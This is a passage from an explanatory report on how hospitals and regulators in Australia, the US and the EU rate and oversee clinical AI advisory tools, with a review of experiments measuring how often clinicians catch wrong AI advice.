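| Does it meet the national regulator's definition of a medical device? | Unsure. It depends on whether selecting patients for home care is a medical purpose. |
| Does it support or perform a clinical task in diagnosis, treatment or monitoring? | Yes. It helps to decide where a patient receives treatment. |
| Does it automate a decision that a person used to make and that has a meaningful impact? | No. Clinicians still decide, although the tool influences whom they consider. |
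| Does it interact directly with patients or the public? | No. |
| Does it handle health information in new ways, such as overseas processing? | Probably not, if the data stay in the hospital's existing systems. |
| Does it adapt, or receive updates that could change how it performs? | Unsure. It depends on whether the hospital retrains it. |

The department tells health services to consider the answers together and in context, and not to treat any single answer as decisive. If an answer is "unsure", the health service should talk early with the relevant specialists, such as the clinical governance or privacy team.

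Only the answer to the third question depends on whether a person still makes the decision. A tool that only makes recommendations gets a "no" there, but it will usually get a "yes" to the second question. The department includes that question because AI that materially influences clinical decisions may put patients at risk. A tool therefore can't get a low rating just because a clinician makes the final decision.

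Counting the "yes" answers would be more consistent than using judgement, but cruder. HEART has one definite "yes", and so would a chatbot that tells visitors where to park, because it interacts with the public. Judgement can separate those two cases, but it can also lead two hospitals that give identical answers about the same product to review it very differently. The guidance has no scoring rule that would show which hospital was mistaken.

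Every tool, however low its risk, must go through a minimum evaluation of its expected benefits, privacy, cyber security, data governance, staff training and workflow. For clinical tools, the department also wants health services to identify where human review is mandatory and to monitor for signs that staff are relying on the tool too much. This provision probably benefits patients more than the choice of tier does, because it addresses how clinicians use the advice after launch. The department does not prescribe a method for this monitoring, so a health service could satisfy the provision with a careful audit or with a line in a training module.

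For tools that present higher risks, the department endorses the Alfred Health checklist. Health services may use it selectively, as a guide.

### Advice that still needs the regulator

A tool with a clinical purpose may need approval from the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's medical device regulator, whatever risk rating the health service gives it. The Victorian Department of Health's *Standards for the use of AI in Victorian Public Health Services*, also from May 2026, sets out when approval is needed. The tool must be on the national register of therapeutic goods, meet the TGA's criteria for exclusion, or qualify for an exemption for low-risk clinical decision support.

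To qualify for the exemption, a tool must do more than leave the decision to a clinician. According to the department's summary of the rules, exempt software must be transparent about how it generates recommendations and must give health professionals the information they need to understand and verify them easily. Software that generates recommendations with proprietary analysis or AI models does not qualify.

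Under the exemption, a clinician's judgement counts in the software's favour only if the clinician has a practical way to check the advice. For example, a program might apply a published guideline to calculate an antibiotic dose. A doctor who doubts the answer can look up the guideline, check the patient's weight and kidney function, and repeat the calculation. A machine-learning model might instead combine 60 measurements, using weights learned from old records. The doctor can see the score and perhaps the main factors behind it, but can't repeat the calculation at the bedside.

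Doctors don't need to understand a model to check its warning about a patient, because they can examine the patient. But this doesn't help with cases the tool misses. The exclusion of AI models may still be too broad. For example, a ten-item score with published weights could be easy to verify even if its developers used machine learning to choose the items.

The supplier of an exempt product must still notify the TGA within 30 working days of supplying the software, meet the relevant safety and performance principles, and report adverse events. The TGA can also order a recall.

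The standards apply equally to tools that a hospital builds for its own use, and the hospital then takes on the supplier's responsibilities. A team does not need approval while it is developing a tool, but it does before routine clinical use. A live clinical trial of an unregistered tool requires a notification to the TGA. If selecting patients for home care counts as a clinical purpose, these rules cover HEART too.

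The department illustrates the rules with a portal that a hospital uses to manage patients after surgery. The portal originally only stored information, and the TGA would probably have had no interest in it. The hospital then adds a machine-learning algorithm that identifies deteriorating patients and notifies their clinicians. The algorithm doesn't order tests or change treatment. The department nevertheless concludes that the portal is now a medical device, and that using it is non-compliant unless it is on the register or there is evidence that an exclusion or exemption applies. If the algorithm is a separate product designed to identify deterioration, its vendor is responsible for approval. The hospital is responsible if the portal can't work as intended without the algorithm.

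The same notifier would probably count as moderate risk on the Alfred Health form. A hospital could follow that tier's review schedule in full and still be using an unapproved medical device.

The department is less strict about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. It accepts them if the health service has approved the product, uses it only for documentation, and requires clinicians to review, edit and approve every note. Formally, this is because most manufacturers do not market scribes as medical devices. There is also a practical difference, since the clinician was in the room and can compare the draft with what the patient said, whereas a surgeon who gets no notification has nothing to compare. If a scribe starts to suggest diagnoses or treatments, the department wants the health service to reassess it under the stricter standard.

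### One tool, several ratings

Rating schemes also differ. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, August 2026) sorts clinical AI tools into green, yellow and red. Green tools need only standard professional oversight. Yellow tools need safeguards including local validation, mandatory human review, audit trails and an error-reporting process. Under this scheme, hospitals should avoid red tools, such as those that prescribe autonomously, unless formal evidence and governance are in place.

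The table applies three schemes to three advisory tools. Where a scheme does not name the tool, the entry is an interpretation of the scheme's wording. The last column uses FAIR-AI, the method that Wells and colleagues describe.

| Tool | Alfred Health form | Traffic light | FAIR-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a patient's chart for a doctor to review | Moderate, if the doctor uses it to plan care | Green | Longer review, if it supports diagnosis or treatment |
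| List of inpatients who may be suited to home care | Moderate | Yellow | Longer review |
| Warning that a ward patient may be deteriorating | Moderate | Yellow | Longer review, then moderate or high |

The chart summary is in the lowest tier of one scheme and the middle tier of another, although the software and the doctor's role are the same in both. Abdelqader and colleagues rate risk by the type of task and regard summarising as fairly safe. The Alfred Health rating depends on whether the output informs care, and a summary that omits a penicillin allergy could do that. Ratings can vary even more under the third scheme, the 2025 hospital proposal *Navigating Healthcare AI Governance*, which would rate the summary high if the patient were in intensive care.

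The schemes also use clinical review differently. On the Alfred Health form, a tool is rated moderate risk partly because it needs a clinician's judgement. In the traffic-light scheme, the hospital rates the tool first, and a yellow rating then makes clinician review compulsory, along with local validation and the other safeguards. The second approach is safer because the hospital does not lower its risk estimate to account for a review that nobody has yet shown to work.

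A rating of "low" or "moderate" therefore means little without the name of the scheme. If a vendor claims its product is low-risk, the hospital should ask which form the vendor used and what the answers were.

### Who fills in the form

The case for reviewing low-risk tools lightly is strong. After the intake questions, the Alfred Health checklist has more than 70 items, many of which allow answers of up to 250 words. A committee that required all of this for software that rewords appointment letters would have less time to review a sepsis alert. Small and rural hospitals may have no one to do the work. Hospital departments might also stop telling the committee about new tools if every proposal took months. The framework and the department both argue for proportionate review on similar grounds.

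Applicants classify their own tools. At Alfred Health, the project team completes the checklist, including the question about clinical risk, and in the digital version the team's intake answers determine which later questions appear. One later question covers whether users can override the tool, how often they agree with it and why they depart from its advice. This is the closest the checklist comes to measuring how often clinicians catch the tool's mistakes, although high agreement could mean either that the tool is usually right or that nobody is checking. If a hospital reserves this question for full reviews, a team that ticks "low" because it believes clinicians will catch mistakes will never see the question that would have tested that belief.

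People who have spent a year developing a tool can answer wrongly in good faith, because they tend to think well of it and may know a lot about its accuracy but very little about how tired staff respond to it on a night shift. A wrong answer may also go uncorrected for a long time, because a low-risk tool has no fixed review date after the first year.

The framework has some protection against this. Applicants must declare conflicts of interest, the head of the department has to endorse the form, and the committee checks whether the team has described the risks clearly. Comparing answers to the intake questions can also expose a doubtful one. The tenth question is whether the tool's outputs will directly influence patient care, and a "yes" there is hard to reconcile with a "low" on the eighth. A digital form could flag that combination.

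A hospital could go further and let someone else choose the tier, as FAIR-AI does by giving the screening questions to a data scientist. A committee could also take a few low-rated tools each year and rate them again without looking at the original answers. Nobody knows yet how much difference such measures would make. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation warns in its evidence brief, *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, that many of the solutions it lists are theoretical or come from expert opinion, and that health systems have not tested them.

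## Medical device law in the United States and the European Union

Device law determines whether a regulator or an independent assessor examines the evidence for an AI tool before it reaches a hospital, and so how much of the checking falls to the hospital. Some tools arrive with only the developer's assurances. If a sepsis alert is not regulated, for example, the hospital's committee may be the first people outside the company to ask whether it works.

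Committees also use the legal categories. The first of Victoria's six risk questions is whether the tool meets the regulator's definition of a medical device. Two common reasons for a low rating are that clinicians have time to check the advice and can see its basis. Both are also factors in US law. Committees can easily take "not a medical device" to mean "low risk", although the two are different.

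### The four US conditions

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded some software from the legal definition of a medical device. Such software does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Decision-support software is excluded only if it meets all four conditions below, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains with dozens of examples. The guidance is not legally binding, but it describes how the agency intends to act.

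| Condition | What it requires | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The software does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment | Software that reads a heart tracing to detect an irregular rhythm |
| Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or guidelines | Software that turns CT images into a radiotherapy plan |
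| Recommendation | It supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment | An insulin calculator for patients to use themselves |
| Reviewable basis | It enables the professional to review the basis of the advice independently, so that he or she is not meant to rely primarily on it | Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing what it considered |

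The type of input can be enough to make a tool a device, whatever the clinician's role. One blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern. Vital signs taken at separate visits generally do not form a pattern, while hourly heart rates and oxygen levels do in the FDA's example of an alert for deteriorating patients. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two kinds of input. A developer that adapts its score from occasional ward observations to wearable sensors could therefore turn an unregulated product into a device, even though the doctor's job stays the same.

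For tools that only make recommendations, the most important condition is that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA advises developers to state the tool's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. Developers should also describe in plain language how the method works, what data it was based on and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should show relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values. Unlike the Australian exemption, this condition allows proprietary software and machine-learning models if the developer explains them well enough.

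In the mammogram example, the software gives the doctor a list of follow-up options, and the doctor makes the final decision. The developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, the decision is not urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to study the evidence. The FDA still classes the software as a device because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables led to the advice, and so cannot check the recommendation.

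However, the condition concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. A tool can come with a good explanation that doctors on a busy ward never open. The FDA says that developers may in some cases need usability testing to check whether their design meets the condition, but it sets no minimum for how often clinicians must catch the tool's errors.

### Risk scores and urgent alerts, from 2022 to 2026

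In September 2022, the FDA interpreted the recommendation condition narrowly. According to *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, software failed the condition if it supported a time-critical decision or gave a specific diagnostic or treatment output, such as a risk score for a particular disease. On that reading, a calculator that estimated a patient's chance of a heart attack at 14% was a device, however clearly it explained the calculation.

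The guidance surprised some experts, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). The news site STAT led with the FDA's new position that it should regulate AI tools that warn of sepsis. Many hospitals were already using such tools, including one from Epic, which makes software for electronic patient records.

Critics said the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. The regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson made this objection to the time-critical test in BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent*, and argued that the guidance unduly restricted both developers and the physicians who use their products. Senator Bill Cassidy, who now chairs the Senate health committee, also said the guidance departed from the Act. The 2022 approach could also have perverse effects, because the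 FDA accepted lists of options but not a single specific answer. A developer whose software could identify the one suitable antibiotic therefore had a reason to add two worse ones.

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comments. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes this as unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". On 29 January, the FDA issued a corrected version that removed a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

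The current guidance still says that a specific output fails the recommendation condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events. The regulatory position of these products is less secure than that of software that meets all four conditions, because the FDA could end this policy by revising the guidance again, without a change in the law.

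The FDA also changed its reasoning about urgency, which it now treats mainly as part of the reviewable-basis condition, because a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations, and distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because no prompt appeared. This partly answers Thompson's objection, because although the Act does not mention urgency, it requires that the clinician be able to review the advice, which takes time.

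The insurer Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* says the revision significantly relaxes the rules, while the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls it incremental. Either description can be right, depending on the tool. The change is large for a long-range risk score, but a sepsis alert remains a device.

### A sepsis alert and a ten-year heart-risk score

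The table applies the current conditions to two common tools. The sepsis alert is assumed to use laboratory results and occasional observations, and the heart-risk score is assumed to use age, weight, smoking history, blood pressure and an ordinary blood test.

| Condition | Sepsis alert | Ten-year heart-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Met, but not if it analyses frequent readings from monitors | Met |
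| Information | Met | Met |
| Recommendation | Not met, because the alarm is a specific diagnostic output | A specific output, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Reviewable basis | Not met, because the decision is urgent | Met if the developer explains the score and shows the patient's data |
| Result | A regulated device | No FDA review in practice |

The FDA's list of devices includes software that warns of sepsis. If an alert appears for a man with a fever and falling blood pressure, the doctor on call can examine him and may well find that the alert is wrong. But the examination does not show how the software reached its warning, and the doctor has no time to review that.

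With the heart-risk score, a doctor might see that a 58-year-old woman's result is surprisingly high, find that her record wrongly lists her as a smoker, correct it and recalculate the score. The doctor and patient can discuss treatment at the next appointment. The score also produces a number for every patient, so the doctor can question a result that seems too low, whereas a sepsis alert shows nothing when it misses a case.

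The FDA does not say exactly which cases count as urgent. The same heart-risk software would be a device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA is lenient toward software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings is a device, partly because the FDA considers the decision time-critical. A developer could therefore argue either way about a score for emergency admission in the next 30 days.

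Clinicians can miss errors even when they have time to check, as happened with the fault in QRISK2, a heart-risk score. A doctor can correct a wrong smoking history in one record but has little chance of noticing a fault that makes many patients' scores slightly too low.

### Informing, driving and deciding

EU law assesses risk by the consequences of a wrong output. Its guidance draws on a table from IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), which ranks software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the software's role in the decision, from category I (least potential impact) to category IV (greatest).

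| Patient's condition | Informs a decision | Drives a decision | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Software informs a decision if it offers options or gathers information without prompting immediate or near-term action. It drives a decision if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by identifying early signs of disease. The last column covers software whose output leads to immediate or near-term action, such as software that makes a diagnosis. A clinician can still be involved in that last category, so a tool that only makes recommendations can appear in any of the three columns.

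A sepsis alert picks up early signs of a critical condition, which puts it in category III. If the developer said that the alert merely informs staff, it would drop to category II, but it could not reach category I because the patient's condition would still be critical. The heart-risk score is harder to place. If it helps a doctor and patient discuss how to prevent a serious condition, it could be in category I, but if a clinic prescribes drugs to everyone above a cut-off, the score drives treatment and category II seems more accurate.

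The table therefore lets a clinician's involvement lower the category, but only to a limited extent. People can still disagree about the category, because the difference between "informs" and "drives" depends on what staff do with the output. A developer describes the intended use before the software has reached most of the wards that will use it.

### Rule 11 and the clinician's final say

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four classes of increasing risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers of most class I devices certify their own products. For devices in class IIa and above, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national authority, has to carry out an assessment.

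Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information used to make diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs at least in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body's processes is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if changes in vital signs could put the patient in immediate danger. Other medical software is in class I.

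Advisory tools fit the first of these descriptions exactly. The rule covers them because clinicians use their output to decide on treatment, so the clinician's final say cannot bring the software down to class I. Joseph's council reasoned in almost the opposite way.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of representatives of the member states, matches the categories in the international table to the classes in the rule. In its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised in June 2025), category IV corresponds to class III, category III to class IIb, and categories I and II to class IIa. A tool that only informs a decision about a non-serious condition is therefore in the same class as one that informs a decision about a critical condition.

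On this reading, the sepsis alert is in class IIb. The wording of Rule 11 could support class III, because a doctor who wrongly withholds antibiotics may cause a death. The heart-risk score would be in class IIa, although someone who goes without preventive treatment because of a wrong score could also die. If assessors counted every conceivable death, very little clinical software would remain in the lower classes. Under the guidance, they avoid this by considering how directly the output leads to action, but the guidance is not legally binding.

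In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation, including Rule 11. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, a Commission official said the aim was to match software classes more closely to clinical risk and avoid classifying products too high. In *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025), Baker McKenzie expects some software to move to a lower class and no longer need a notified body, but Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* says almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above. If Baker McKenzie is right, hospitals would have to check more advisory tools without the help of an independent assessment.

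### Tools that a hospital makes for itself

Article 5(5) of the regulation lets European hospitals make and use their own devices without a notified body's approval, under certain conditions. The hospital must work under a suitable quality management system, document the device's design and performance, publish a declaration about it, and review experience from clinical use. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market could meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance. The device still has to meet the general safety and performance requirements, and the hospital cannot make it on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity.

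Suppose a hospital trains a sepsis model on its own records, and another hospital in the same city wants to use it. The first hospital cannot simply hand the model over. The second could buy a similar alert from a company, but the company would need a notified body's assessment. Only the company's alert would have gone through an outside review before use, even if both alerts were equally accurate and had the same effect on patients.

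The exemption has a reasonable basis, since a hospital may understand its own records and staff better than a distant supplier, and its developers can watch the tool in use. But those developers can be too close to their own work to assess it objectively, and so can the applicants in Victoria who rate their own tools. Hospitals must justify the lack of an equivalent product, which may become harder as companies sell more sepsis alerts. The Commission's proposal would make the exemption more flexible, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules* (2025). This could increase the number of tools that only the hospital has assessed.

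### The AI Act's additional duties

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, covering risk management, data quality, record keeping, accuracy and human oversight. According to MDCG (2025), a set of answers endorsed jointly with the EU's AI Board, a medical tool is high-risk if the AI is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device also requires assessment by a notified body.

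A tool's device class therefore determines whether it is high-risk under the AI Act. An AI tool in class IIa, IIb or III has to meet the additional requirements, while an ordinary class I tool does not. The AI Act does not raise a tool's device class. Rule 11 puts advisory tools in class IIa or above, so most of them will be high-risk AI systems even though a clinician makes the decisions.

In-house devices fall outside this route because no notified body assesses them. The AI Act has a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients. A hospital that builds a triage tool for its own emergency department should therefore check that list before assuming the high-risk duties do not apply.

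Article 14 addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the provision, the requirement to remain aware of this bias applies in particular to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. EU lawmakers thus recognised that people reviewing a system's advice need support, whereas many hospital assessors give a tool a lower risk rating because it only advises.

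A nurse who reads a supplier's training warning about over-reliance might still accept a wrong score months later. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but does not specify what share of errors they must catch. How well oversight works also depends heavily on the hospital, which controls staffing and workload. The Act separately requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital could reasonably ask the supplier for experiments showing that the tool's design helps clinicians find errors.

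These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them:

- High-risk AI in medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.
- The separately listed high-risk uses, including emergency triage, have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

In the preamble, lawmakers gave late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision as reasons. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A sepsis alert that a private clinic buys in 2027 might therefore never have to meet the requirements if its design stays much the same, whereas the same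 alert in a public hospital could have to meet them by that date.

Manufacturers had asked for device law alone to govern medical AI. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the European Parliament supported a version of this idea, but the compromise of May 2026 left medical devices under both device law and the AI Act. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit where device law already gives equal or better protection, and these may include human oversight. The proposed revision of the device regulation would go further and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent, so the dispute over which law should govern them could resume before the duties take effect.

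### The case for each approach

A doctor may look up a patient's risk in a printed chart without asking whether the FDA has cleared it. Software that performs the same published calculation and shows each step gives the doctor the same opportunity to check the result. An official review before sale would add cost and delay, and it could discourage developers from updating the software when medical guidelines change. The US conditions also encourage developers to be open, because those that disclose their inputs, methods and test results may avoid the expense of regulation.

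This argument is weaker for a complex model, since a clinician can rarely tell from a description of the training data that the model is wrong about a particular patient. The US approach also relies heavily on the developer, because no law requires a company to get the FDA's agreement before deciding that its product meets the four conditions.

The European approach starts from the harm that a wrong decision could cause and does not assume that clinicians will prevent it. This is sensible when nobody has measured how often clinicians catch a tool's errors. It also allows one specialist assessor to examine a product before hundreds of hospitals buy it. Many hospitals could not do this assessment themselves, as HSSIB found in English trusts.

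The European Commission's evaluation of the current EU device rules found unnecessary expense, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices, as Amand-Eeckhout (2026) reports for the European Parliament's research service. Patients can suffer if a useful alerting tool becomes available two years late. Class IIa also covers such a wide range of software that a hospital learns little from the class alone.

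The US legal test, whether the clinician can check the advice, is more useful to a hospital deciding how far to trust clinical review. The European rules are more cautious about assuming that the clinician can. A good assessment would use both approaches by identifying what the clinician can use to check a recommendation, then giving the check little weight until there is evidence that it works.

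### What an exemption says about safety

A tool can escape outside review for several reasons, and they leave the hospital with different things to find out.

| Reason for the lack of review | What it establishes | What the hospital still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The tool has no medical purpose | The developer does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment | Whether staff use it in decisions about patients |
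| The developer says it meets the four US conditions | The developer believes that a professional can review its basis | Whether the advice is accurate, and whether staff review it |
| The FDA is exercising enforcement discretion | The FDA does not currently intend to enforce the device rules | The same, and whether the FDA's policy has changed |
| A European hospital made it in-house | The hospital has taken responsibility for its safety | Much of what a notified body would otherwise have examined |

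Joseph's length-of-stay tool probably belongs in the first row, because its purpose was administrative, even though case managers used it to plan discharges.

Some invented figures illustrate the second row. Suppose a heart-risk score meets every US condition but gives misleading results for 200 of the 10,000 patients it scores. Doctors open the explanation for one patient in ten and spot every error in those cases. If the errors are spread evenly, the doctors catch 20 and miss 180. The score would still qualify for the exemption, because the developer gave doctors a way to review it.

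An exemption is not evidence of danger either. Many exempt tools are simple and well tested, and the mammogram software in the FDA's example might give excellent advice despite being a device. Regulatory clearance cannot establish how a tool will perform with a particular hospital's records and staff, so both cleared and exempt tools still need local validation.

A hospital can make some use of an exemption by asking the developer to explain in writing how the product qualifies. For a US tool, a good answer would list the inputs, the validation results and the information a clinician sees about each patient. The committee could then give that information to a few of its own doctors, along with some cases in which the tool was wrong, and see how many of the errors they notice.

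## Experiments on whether clinicians catch wrong advice

Researchers have run many experiments in which they show doctors cases where a tool was wrong and count the errors the doctors notice. A hospital can do the same on a smaller scale with its own doctors. The researchers' results vary widely. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions they saw, while in another, intensive care doctors stopped more than four-fifths of the dangerous ones. Much of the difference is probably due to how easily the clinicians could check the advice.

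### Trained doctors and a faulty chatbot

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The training covered how to judge a model's answers critically. In the trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, had access to error-free recommendations, while the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

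Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning in each case. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with partly faulty advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's registration, describes a scoring system designed specifically to detect uncritical acceptance of errors, so a simpler measure is a useful check. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly faulty advice.

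The second group's average of roughly 76% combines three cases with sound advice and three with faulty advice. If these doctors matched the first group's 90.5% on the sound cases, they got only about 62% of the faulty ones right. Some of them had not opened the advice, so the figure for doctors who read a wrong recommendation could be even lower.

Every participant had received the training, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. The trial also had no group that worked without AI. But the result does weaken the case for listing AI training as a control in a hazard log, because completing the training is not evidence that staff will catch the tool's errors.

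### How accuracy can rise while errors get through

Measuring a catch rate directly requires each doctor's answer before and after the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) collected both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six doctors who treat skin disease, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the doctor saw the choice made by CORA, an AI tool that searches guidelines and a textbook and shows excerpts from them as sources. The doctor judged whether each excerpt supported CORA's choice, then kept or changed the original answer. CORA made enough errors that the researchers did not need to plant any.

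The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Overall accuracy doesn't show how the doctors responded to wrong advice, so the table groups the published counts by whether CORA was right.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right before seeing it | Doctor right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
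| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the doctor ended with the right answer in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34%. On those questions the doctors would have done better without the tool. The average still went up because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a similar split in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, where correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely but wrong advice lowered accuracy below its level without AI.

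Chanda and colleagues give a higher figure, 65%, because they count only the 48 decisions in which the doctor started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one. That figure is a fair measure of how well doctors keep to a correct judgement. The 34% is more useful for a risk assessment, because a doctor who would have made a mistake unaided is poorly equipped to catch the tool's mistake. In the other 44 decisions, the doctor's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, and the doctor's final answer was never right. Some of those doctors may have rejected CORA's answer and kept a different wrong one, which would not have helped the patient.

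CORA gives about 125 wrong answers in every 1,000. If clinicians caught 65% of them, 44 would go uncaught, and if they caught 34%, 83 would.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of them, a wrong AI estimate moved an expert from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. The paper calls this an automation bias rate of about 7%. This rate does not show how often the experts caught wrong advice, because the 560 estimates include those for which the AI was right. Correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct side 29 times, so harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones.

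### Dangerous doses in a simulated intensive care unit

The best evidence that clinicians reject bad advice comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). At Imperial College London, 38 intensive care doctors each made a simulated ward round of six patients with sepsis. The simulation suite had a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation, and chose again. The doctors thought the recommendations came from an AI tool, but the researchers had written them.

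Each doctor received six recommendations from the tool, four of which were safe. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in the dose of a pressure-raising drug for a patient with infected heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The doctors also said whether they would stop the tool if it were about to give the dose automatically.

The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and did not stop about 13. The paper's abstract gives 92%, which also counts doctors who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion. Counting those requests is reasonable on a ward where a senior doctor is available. However, doctors had asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so some of the later requests may not have been a response to the dangerous dose. An assessor would therefore be safer using 83%.

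The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of this was ordinary disagreement, since doctors who had the same information about a patient chose very different doses. But a high catch rate can come partly from a general tendency to reject recommendations, since a doctor who rejected all of them would catch every error while gaining nothing from the tool.

Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch. The doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the stopping rate. A dose 20% too high would be a harder test. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe labels when the researchers tried out the cases on other doctors. Participants were under no time pressure. They knew that the tool had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it on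 new patients. They were also prompted to think about stopping it by a direct question, which nobody would ask on a normal shift.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then followed a script to try to change the doctor's mind. The nurse persuaded two doctors, both junior, to accept an unsafe dose they had decided to stop. That is too few for a reliable rate, but it shows that a colleague's confidence in a tool can lead a doctor to accept unsafe advice they had already rejected.

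Most doctors writing emergency department discharge notes also caught an obvious error. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked with that draft deleted the invented treatment, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. Six drafts left something out, but the same doctors omitted the same items more than half the time when they wrote notes by hand. The researchers took this to mean that the items were unimportant, but it may also show that omissions are harder to notice than false additions.

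### Wrong labels and missing prompts on mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known earlier experiment in 2023. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

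| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect the share of errors that readers caught, and even the most experienced readers corrected fewer than half. Grading a mammogram takes fine judgement, so a wrong grade is harder to notice than a massive overdose. It might also do less harm, if the woman would have had the same follow-up with the correct grade.

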